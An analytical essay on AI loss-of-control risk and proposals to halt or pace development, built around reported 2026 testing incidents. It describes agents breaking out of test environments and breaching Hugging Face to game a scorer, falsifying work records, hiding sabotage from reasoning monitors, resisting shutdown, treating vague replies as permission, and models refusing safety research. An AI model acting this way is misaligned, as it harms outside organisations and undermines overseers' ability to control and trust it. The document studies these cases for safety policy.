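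AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only listed parts of the environment were in scope. Clear wording had ended Gemini's resistance to shutdown, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on unlisted targets. This supports the critic who doubted that developers could rely on instructions alone, though the two tests involved different models and very different tasks.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The result shows that asking for permission is a poor safeguard if the system treats a vague answer as consent. It doesn't show that Astra would defy a direct refusal, and a supervisor who answered "no" might have stopped it.

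AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation. This could have made it more reckless, because nobody would be hurt, or more careful, because someone might be assessing it. AISI thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, partly because of earlier incidents. In one AISI evaluation, for example, agents went beyond their limits 19 times in 10 of 122 runs, although OpenAI notes that nobody had told them explicitly how they could use the open internet.

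The ranking was reversed in OpenAI's own tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. The security company Socket, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, quotes another OpenAI result, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent.

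Both sets of results could be right. A model can learn to respect limits in the kinds of situations its developers thought of and still break them in others. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its tests did not show that the model was reliable elsewhere.

Apollo Research had much the same difficulty with Astra as with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo said that because Astra showed more awareness of being tested, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment" (quoted by Transformer). This weakens both reassuring and alarming conclusions, but in practice it affects developers' reassurances most, since they usually rest on low rates.

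### Overreach, imitation or a search for power?

A model that blocks its own shutdown is seeking power on a small scale, whatever the cause. But the cause affects what the model is likely to do next.

The simplest explanation for many of these results is overreach. Training rewards a model for finishing tasks, so it learns to finish them even by forbidden means. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations at least some of the time. AISI defined cheating as doing something prohibited or out of scope to achieve the task's goal. Sol tried it in 12.6 per cent of tests. Overreach also explains why Gemini stopped resisting shutdown once its task was done. An overreaching agent can cause serious damage, but it has no reason to keep what it has taken once the task is done.

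AISI says that cheating depends substantially on a model's training, including its alignment training, and not only on its raw capability (The Decoder). OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Anthropic's Claude models more often bypassed the restrictions of their test environment. These differences would probably be smaller if models cheated simply because they were capable enough to see that it was useful. They suggest that developers can reduce cheating, though nobody has yet shown how to eliminate it.

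Imitation better explains some of the stranger results. Models learn from human writing, which is full of people who fight for survival, threaten their enemies and protect their friends. In a 2026 study from the University of California, AI models acted to protect other AI models from shutdown, which the researchers called "peer preservation". Fortune (2026) reports that the models may have been copying the human instinct to protect loved ones and even strangers. The researchers also suggested, as explanations, a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity".

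Instrumental convergence doesn't easily explain peer preservation. A robot told to fetch coffee has no reason to protect another robot unless that robot helps it get the coffee. Assistants also resorted to blackmail when their replacements had the same goals, which is easier to understand if the models were playing the part of a threatened employee. Models playing a part could still do harm, and their behaviour could be hard to predict because it would depend on which story the situation resembled.

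Premise A depends on the last explanation, that the model seeks power because power is useful for many goals. Clear evidence would be a model that collected money, passwords or computing power that its task didn't require, kept them afterwards, and did this in many unrelated tasks without a dramatic story to prompt it. None of these experiments shows that pattern.

An AI that wanted power would have a lot to gain from sabotaging the research meant to keep AI under control. AISI has also tested for this, and found no sabotage by GPT-5, two Claude models or an early version of a third. Two of the Claude models often refused to take part in safety research that they described as inappropriate or concerning, such as work that would reduce a model's autonomy. An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, because the researchers know about it and can use another model.

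Clean test results can't rule out the patient, deceptive system that Carlsmith described, but they aren't evidence for it either. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that current models sometimes break limits, deceive people and resist shutdown, mostly in ways that overreach or imitation can explain.

The critic's point about instrumental reasoning still matters for future systems. An AI that will do almost anything to complete a task can become dangerous without a separate desire for power. If developers gave it a long, open-ended task, it might gather resources and avoid interference to finish it. Overreach would then produce the behaviour that premise A predicts.

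### Could an AI system take over?

The abilities that matter most for an AI system trying to take power include breaking into computer systems, copying itself to other machines, obtaining money and computing power, and avoiding detection. GPT-4 was poor at several of these in 2023. AISI has since built RepliBench, which tests the abilities an AI would need to replicate itself, and SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of the closed environments meant to contain them.

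In December 2025 AISI reported early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments. None of the models it had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. That finding is now out of date, because Astra's unauthorised attacks came less than a year later. In December AISI also estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete without human direction was doubling every eight months. By May 2026 it said the doubling had become faster and recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

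The strongest evidence about hacking ability comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. AISI gave the models the goal of gaining administrative control of the research systems, but no method. In December 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in every completed run, while Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical time and cost:

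| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newer model needed little more than a third as much time as the older one. According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulated networks.

The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off some of the network's usual protections. A fault in the network also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Most importantly, no human or AI security team was trying to stop them. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But AISI thought a bigger budget,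 better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

Even an AI that broke into every company it targeted would be far from a takeover. AISI supplied the computers in this test and could have switched them off. An AI that escaped would have to obtain its own computing power and keep it while people tried to take it back. It would still depend on people for electricity and chips. Zero Energy tests none of this, but it shows that AI systems have quickly gained one important ability.

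There is also some evidence that AI systems can avoid detection. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could hide that it was deliberately underperforming, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage without OpenAI's internal monitors noticing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary text, and it stresses that its findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to hide. They are therefore evidence of what Astra can do, not of what it tends to do. But if a later model tried to deceive its developers, reading its reasoning would be a less reliable way to find out.

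OpenAI rates Astra's cybersecurity ability as Critical, the first time it has given a model that rating. It judges Astra's alignment favourably overall, but developers can't base such judgements only on tests run before deployment. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use Claude Mythos Preview more widely as an agent, but later acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after the review, during monitored internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argues that developers should therefore rely less on tests before deployment and more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue. That approach can catch problems that a short test misses, but only if the people running the system notice them in time and can still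 stop it.

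## What do the incidents of 2026 show about professional care?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI found that AI agents they were testing had attacked, or tried to attack, real companies and people. These organisations have as much expertise as anyone, since OpenAI and Anthropic had built the models themselves and AISI's job is to test such models.

These incidents are the closest thing to a field test of level 2 on Crawford's scale, at which a technology is safe if trained professionals use it very carefully. The test is imperfect because the professionals had switched off some of the usual safeguards to find out how well the models could hack.

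### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model that it did not plan to release. In each task, an agent receives software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The agents had no direct access to the internet and were supposed to have no contact with one another, but they could all fetch software from the same internal store.

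Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that 198 of them have never been solved by any model. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent. Agents that couldn't solve a task kept looking for other ways to pass, and the store was one of the few things they could reach.

Agents had misused the store before. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. OpenAI had several chances to deal with this before an outside company was harmed.

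| Date | What OpenAI's staff or monitoring systems noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | An alert about agents probing the internal network, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test | The staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert after the store had crashed; investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the store, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July |
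| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and, a day later, connected them to the attack on Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The company says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the message board's importance when they dealt with the crash in early July.

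By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again by a new route and set up another message board. Two days later, one of them found working login details for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied passwords and some private data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

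Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face knew that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent but not whose, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered its part in the attack when it found Hugging Face passwords among files its agents had stored.

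By then there had also been an incident in OpenAI's own network. On 19 July, agents using a different research model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the store. They then created connections that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

### What the agents were after

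OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour at its offices for six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the main message board. Those 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

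Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag in the wrong way. Fortune (2026), by contrast, reported in July that the agents had been looking for solutions in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's report also describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

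The agents broke into another company to get around a check that OpenAI had never switched on. Any of them could have passed by submitting the flag.

The researchers had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
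| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details in general | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications in detail. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' records, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long. Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose records it was reading. It was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The main finding about motive is more reliable than the exact figures, because it also fits the messages on the board and the projects the agents worked on for days.

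The agents generally knew that they were breaking the rules. One noted that its user had authorised an attack only on the target server, not on Hugging Face. Another admitted that the attack was outside the intended scope but concluded "We should continue" because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Very few held back for ethical reasons, and although a handful considered alerting a human, none did.

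### Breaches at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation. All three involved the test environment of Irregular, an outside testing company, where the models' task was to capture a flag from a practice target. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the environment connected to the internet.

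In the most serious case, described by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that had the same name as a real internet domain. When the model had trouble reaching the fictional company, it found the real one, took login details and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It did this in four runs. An agent could make this mistake while trying to do exactly what it was told, so this case looks more like an industrial accident than the attack on Hugging Face does.

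The earliest of these incidents happened in April, according to PBS. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, discovered them only in the review it published on 30 July, so it took about three months to find out that it had broken into someone else's systems.

AISI noticed much sooner. Between 25 and 28 July, its agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 attempts at a cybersecurity challenge. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and Sol took two. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes agents trying to put malicious code into an open-source project and creating fake people to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

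AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. According to Pinsent Masons, another law firm, AISI's technical report lists this among five possible contributing factors and says that nobody had told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. Cyber Daily reports that staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and began investigating within an hour. They then ended the tests and sealed off the environments. The attempts had failed, and AISI says it knows of no harm to anyone (quoted in Willison, 2026).

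### The case that even experts can't control AI

An advocate of a halt would say these incidents are what we should expect if nobody can use advanced AI safely. The people in charge had built the models or specialised in testing them, and they knew they were running dangerous tests. The models were far weaker than the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Yet it was Hugging Face, the victim, that caught OpenAI's agents, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI hadn't expected behaviour as severe as it found.

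Repairs didn't last long either. OpenAI finished closing the routes it knew about on 6 July, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July. The fault was partly in the agents, which went looking for another way out, so even careful engineers couldn't expect a fix to last as they would with an ordinary fault.

Professionals also run these systems on a scale that makes rare failures likely. Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs come to about one in 47,000. If each run carried that risk independently, the chance of getting through all of them without a breach would be:

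(1 − 1/47,000)¹⁴¹⁰⁰⁶ ≈ 5%

The incidents weren't really independent, because they arose in the same faulty environment, but the calculation shows why a very low failure rate may not be low enough. Three break-ins are embarrassing, but if even one failure could be a takeover, a developer that ran hundreds of thousands of tests would need a rate far below one in 47,000.

Perhaps most worrying, the investigators couldn't read the evidence without help from an AI. A pilot can understand a crash report unaided, but someone who supervises thousands of agents, each producing more text than a person could read in weeks, has to trust other AI systems' accounts of what the agents are doing.

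### The case that the experts weren't careful

The incidents can also be read the opposite way, because much had gone wrong before any agent misbehaved. OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks, let them share a store and its login details, and restarted the tests without understanding what the message board meant. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about something as basic as whether the test was online. AISI gave agents internet access without rules for using it. Level 2 requires both expertise and care, and these experts weren't using the technology very carefully.

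OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as an "outlier scenario" that arose from impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents that led them off course. It also points to missing safeguards. When it repeated the tests with the instructions it gives its commercial coding agents, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by more than 99 per cent. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI checked. OpenAI also says the monitoring of agents' reasoning that it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Anthropic likewise says its normal safeguards would have blocked what its models did.

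The companies made these claims themselves, after the incidents, and OpenAI calls some of its results preliminary. The claims are still plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, and a monitor that read it should have caught many of those plans. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A rule like that might have prevented the whole affair if it had been in place on 27 June.

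The harm was also limited. Agents stole data and caused a great deal of work, but there are no reports that anyone was hurt, and people who discovered the agents cut off their access. Yudkowsky's warning that nobody gets a second try doesn't apply to failures of this size. OpenAI shut down the research model, Anthropic found breaches it would otherwise have missed, and other developers can learn from both.

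The second reading explains the incidents better. Events in which people took too little care can't establish premise B, that no amount of care would be enough. AISI's quick response also suggests that attentive professionals can contain today's agents, though it was lucky that the agents' attempts failed before anyone noticed them.

But this is a poor defence of leaving AI to professionals. Level 2 depends on training, rules and inspections that make experts careful, and in July 2026 the leading companies didn't have them, at least for their own tests. Some of the risk also comes from testing itself, because finding out the most a model can do requires removing the safeguards that restrict it. The incidents therefore support the weaker premise that someone will fail to take enough care, even when careful use is possible.

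### Was it power-seeking?

The attack on Hugging Face was power-seeking in the broad sense. Agents collected passwords, took over servers and gave themselves administrator accounts, 22 of which OpenAI later had to remove. The agents were doing an ordinary test on real networks, so the incident is better evidence of power-seeking than the blackmail experiments, in which researchers wrote a story about an executive's affair to provoke the model.

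OpenAI's findings also suggest where the behaviour came from. Cheating and probing for forbidden access became more common as OpenAI trained the research model, because these behaviours had sometimes earned a reward. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and got its reward. This looks like an example of the power-gaining habits that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung thought training might reward.

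Premise A requires much more than this. The agents sought access to pass a test, and there is no sign that they aimed to control people or to keep what they had gained for some larger purpose. Many volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help other agents cheat. Instrumental convergence predicts that an agent will avoid being switched off, but an agent that shares a goal with hundreds of others can serve that goal by sacrificing itself. People who rely on signs of self-preservation in each system to predict or detect danger may therefore miss the danger from a group.

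The agents also weighed the downsides of their actions, though not the ones Crawford had in mind. One of them set up a device to report on the scorer after its own run had ended, then removed it minutes before finishing because it judged that the risk of failing its task outweighed the benefit. A similar calculation stops the paperclip maker after one check. But the agent considered only the risk to its own task, and agents rarely considered the harm to Hugging Face in such calculations. Among the exceptions, one agent decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's servers, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hijacked account because it would be manipulative.

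Nobody knows whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and the investigation that OpenAI and METR agreed on did not cover that question. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to cover it, and to establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. The agents put great effort into falsifying the records of their work. About 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified entries, mostly small trials. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Agents with the same skills and a reason to deceive their supervisors would have been much harder to catch.

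The Anthropic case that Lowenstein Sandler describes may have been a simple mistake about the target, while the Hugging Face attack and AISI's cases are better described as overreach. The Hugging Face attack shows that overreach can produce theft, deception and a struggle for control of computers without any desire for power as such. Whether an agent wants power matters for predicting what it will do, because overreach gives it no reason to go on once it has passed its test, though an advocate of a halt can fairly say that the victims wouldn't have cared about the difference.

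### Do safety measures only postpone failure?

Cappelen and colleagues offer a reason to hesitate before concluding, as most people would, that developers should prevent such incidents. Preventing small failures may let AI grow more powerful before it fails, which would make the eventual failure worse. If OpenAI's safeguards had held in July, the company might have become more confident in its precautions and built stronger agents with the same behavioral flaws.

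Some invented figures show why the argument deserves attention. Suppose that a small failure costs $10 million and a later catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The small failure serves as a warning, which lowers the chance of the catastrophe. It is worth having if it lowers that chance by more than:

$10 million ÷ $1 trillion = 1 in 100,000

A warning that leads a whole industry to change its methods could easily do that. The attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to discover three breaches that had gone unnoticed for up to three months.

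However, a failure is useful only if people respond to it. OpenAI had warnings in May, June and early July. It carried on after the first two and paused testing for only a few days after the third. It made large changes only after its agents had attacked another company. This supports Cappelen and colleagues to some extent, since a failure that hurts an outsider is harder to ignore. It also shows that people can learn little from small failures.

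The argument also isn't a reason for developers to let their agents attack people. Airlines learn from near misses as well as crashes because pilots report the near misses and investigators study them. If OpenAI had investigated the message board properly in June, it could have had most of the warning while avoiding almost all of the harm.

The argument is stronger against some safety measures than others. Fixing one vulnerability in a software store prevents one kind of escape but doesn't change how the agents behave, so it may well delay failure until they are more capable. Training that stops agents from cheating, or monitoring that improves as they become more capable, could make failure less likely as well as delay it. If every safety measure only delayed a failure that was certain to happen, better precautions would only make that failure more serious, and the safest course would be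 to stop building more powerful systems. Developers who want to continue need measures that make failure less likely, and have to show that these will still work on models more capable than the ones that escaped in July.

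## Which proposals to halt or slow AI fit which level of danger?

People who think OpenAI was merely careless in July 2026 will want it to take more care, while those who think no precautions would work on its future models will want it to stop building them. Crawford's policies for his four levels of danger range from a general ban to no special measures. None of them suits a developer that can use its current system safely but doesn't know whether it could use the next one safely. Many of the proposals made in 2026 are meant to deal with that situation.

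### Bans on building superintelligence

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is a detailed plan for a halt. The halt would begin once the United States and China had the political will to lead a coalition of states, and the plan has no trigger such as an accident or a failed test. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

The draft limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that computer chips do.

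| Size of a new training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

Companies have already trained models above the treaty's upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using such models, because the treaty would restrict only new training.

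Scher and colleagues give two reasons for setting the limit below existing models that they consider safe to use. First, nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and a limit that was too high could be disastrous. Second, better algorithms and data make a model of a given size more capable every year, so a model trained at the limit under the treaty might be far more capable than one of the same size today. For this second reason, the treaty would also prohibit some research into algorithms. This prohibition deals with Finke's objection that a cap on computing power alone would not stop progress.

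Anyone with more than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, or the equivalent would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A rough calculation shows what a smaller, hidden group of chips could do. If each of 16 chips averaged 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100, reaching the prohibited size would take:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years

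The same chips would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks. A cheat could therefore get away with small unapproved runs, but a prohibited run would take years, or many hidden groups working together.

Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using supply records, data on electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips to check whether they were running an existing model or training a new one. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later replace some of these visits. The United States and China would be the first members of a council that governed the agreement, and other powerful states could join. The coalition could use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against countries that refused to take part, and would disrupt the development of superintelligence if necessary.

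This much intrusion makes sense if superintelligence would be at level 1. If careful professionals could build it safely, the treaty would stop them along with everyone else. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also help prevent mass unemployment, wars and the misuse of AI, so people who don't fear misalignment might support it. But they think humanity could probably survive those dangers, and they call a halt the only acceptable answer to misalignment and takeover specifically.

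The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues quote, is much shorter and has far more signatories. In it, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and other people called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would be lifted only once scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and only if the public strongly supported it.

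The scientific condition fits level 1, because the ban would end once scientists agreed that careful people could build superintelligence safely. But a person could sign the statement without believing in level 1, because lifting the ban also requires public support, and voters might reject even a perfectly safe superintelligence to keep their jobs. The statement covers less than the treaty. Companies could keep building more capable systems as long as none of them was superintelligent, which gives little protection if they can't tell beforehand which system will be superintelligent. The treaty's low limit on training is meant to address this problem.

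### Pausing until precautions catch up

If AI is at level 2, a developer should stop when its precautions are inadequate and can continue once it has improved them. Anthropic adopted such a policy in September 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains that the company promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves or helping novices to make biological weapons. If a model was too risky, Anthropic would withhold it until adequate safeguards were in place.

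Anthropic ranks its safeguards by AI Safety Level, or ASL. Unlike on Crawford's scale, a higher number means more danger. In its 2023 policy, the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, but without the detailed tests it had promised for warning signs of ASL-4. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic said its current policy did define the abilities that would require ASL-4.

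In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic alone stopped training models. Fortune (2026) reported that the new policy instead commits the company to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts.

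Kaplan's argument is reasonable if AI is at level 2. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the people least likely to use the technology safely end up in the lead. At level 1, the argument is only partly right. Stopping alone might still save nobody, because a rival could build the fatal system instead. But a careful company's system would be just as deadly as a careless one's, so Anthropic would have reason to seek a treaty rather than build it.

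After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on models it meant to deploy, according to Axios and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It also kept its largest planned run of such training on hold until 28 August.

The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them bypassed safeguards and got onto the internet, according to Business Standard. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. An incident therefore started the pause, and OpenAI could decide when to end it without the agreement of any regulator or rival.

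A government can apply the same principle with more authority. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei urged politicians to move faster. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He based the idea on the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft. Flying an airliner is one of Crawford's examples of level 2.

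This approach is much narrower than a halt. Anthropic's accompanying framework would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wants to inspect the most dangerous models and allow the rest. Its rules would not apply to a company whose largest training run was 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but MIRI's treaty would prohibit a run of that size everywhere, because MIRI wants to keep all developers well below a danger threshold that nobody can locate.

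### Slowing down because the next system is unknown

Amodei now thinks the 2023 open letter asking for a pause of at least six months was premature. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) summarises his reasons: the models of that time couldn't act as coherent agents, deceive or manipulate people, or carry out cyberattacks, and studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

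Amodei later changed his mind about the present. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must slow how fast they improve AI so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to help build their successors (recursive self-improvement) and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to.

His plan, as Alberto describes it in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, had three stages. First, independent evaluators would work inside AI companies. Then companies in the United States and other democracies would coordinate with one another, and eventually there would be some international coordination that included China. Anthropic committed to the first stage, and OpenAI soon did the same. Anthropic can't carry out the other stages without cooperation from others, and Alberto reports that President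 Trump rejected a slowdown.

Two months earlier, Amodei had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) along with 1,385 other employees of AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked only for an international effort, backed by the US government, to develop tools for slowing down. They did not specify what should trigger a slowdown, how long it should last, or what the penalty for breaking it should be.

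Some signatories added comments. Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence, warned that the idea works only if countries do it together, and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that no company or country was willing to stop alone.

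Anthropic and OpenAI had already suggested international arrangements in June. Anthropic pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a coordinated slowdown or pause. It said that all the leading laboratories would have to take part and that there must be a credible way to check they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American, didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down and believed Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's leaders called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has a plan for a much longer delay, which would put off superintelligence until 2040.

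These proposals are less demanding than a halt because they rest on a weaker claim. Their supporters need to show only that developers don't know whether the next system will be at level 1, and that developers could learn more with more time.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 30 November 2026

Anthropic's second essay on pacing, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came with measures that the company could take alone. Amodei begins by claiming that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. This comes close to denying that AI is at level 1, since no choice about how to build a level 1 system would make it safe.

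Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

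The delay was only a partial halt. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay, notes that smaller internal research and development continued. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also begun requiring the most sensitive training to run on computers with tightly restricted access.

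Under the other measure, Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research into making future models more capable until 14 days after it finishes training. Staff may still use the model for safety and security research during that time, once they have confirmed it is safe to use internally. The wait gives human researchers time to examine the new model before it starts to influence the next one.

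Reuters points out that Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone, and sees the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. Anthropic had gone public 11 days before. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

A short wait would do little to slow a company that needs several months to build each model. It would matter more if AI greatly shortened that time. Suppose that every new model had to help build its successor, and that the rest of the work took no time at all. The waiting period would then set the maximum number of generations in a year:

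| Waiting period | Maximum generations a year |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |

The measure would do more to limit the speed of a runaway process than to slow present research, but a wait of only 14 days would still allow that process to move very fast.

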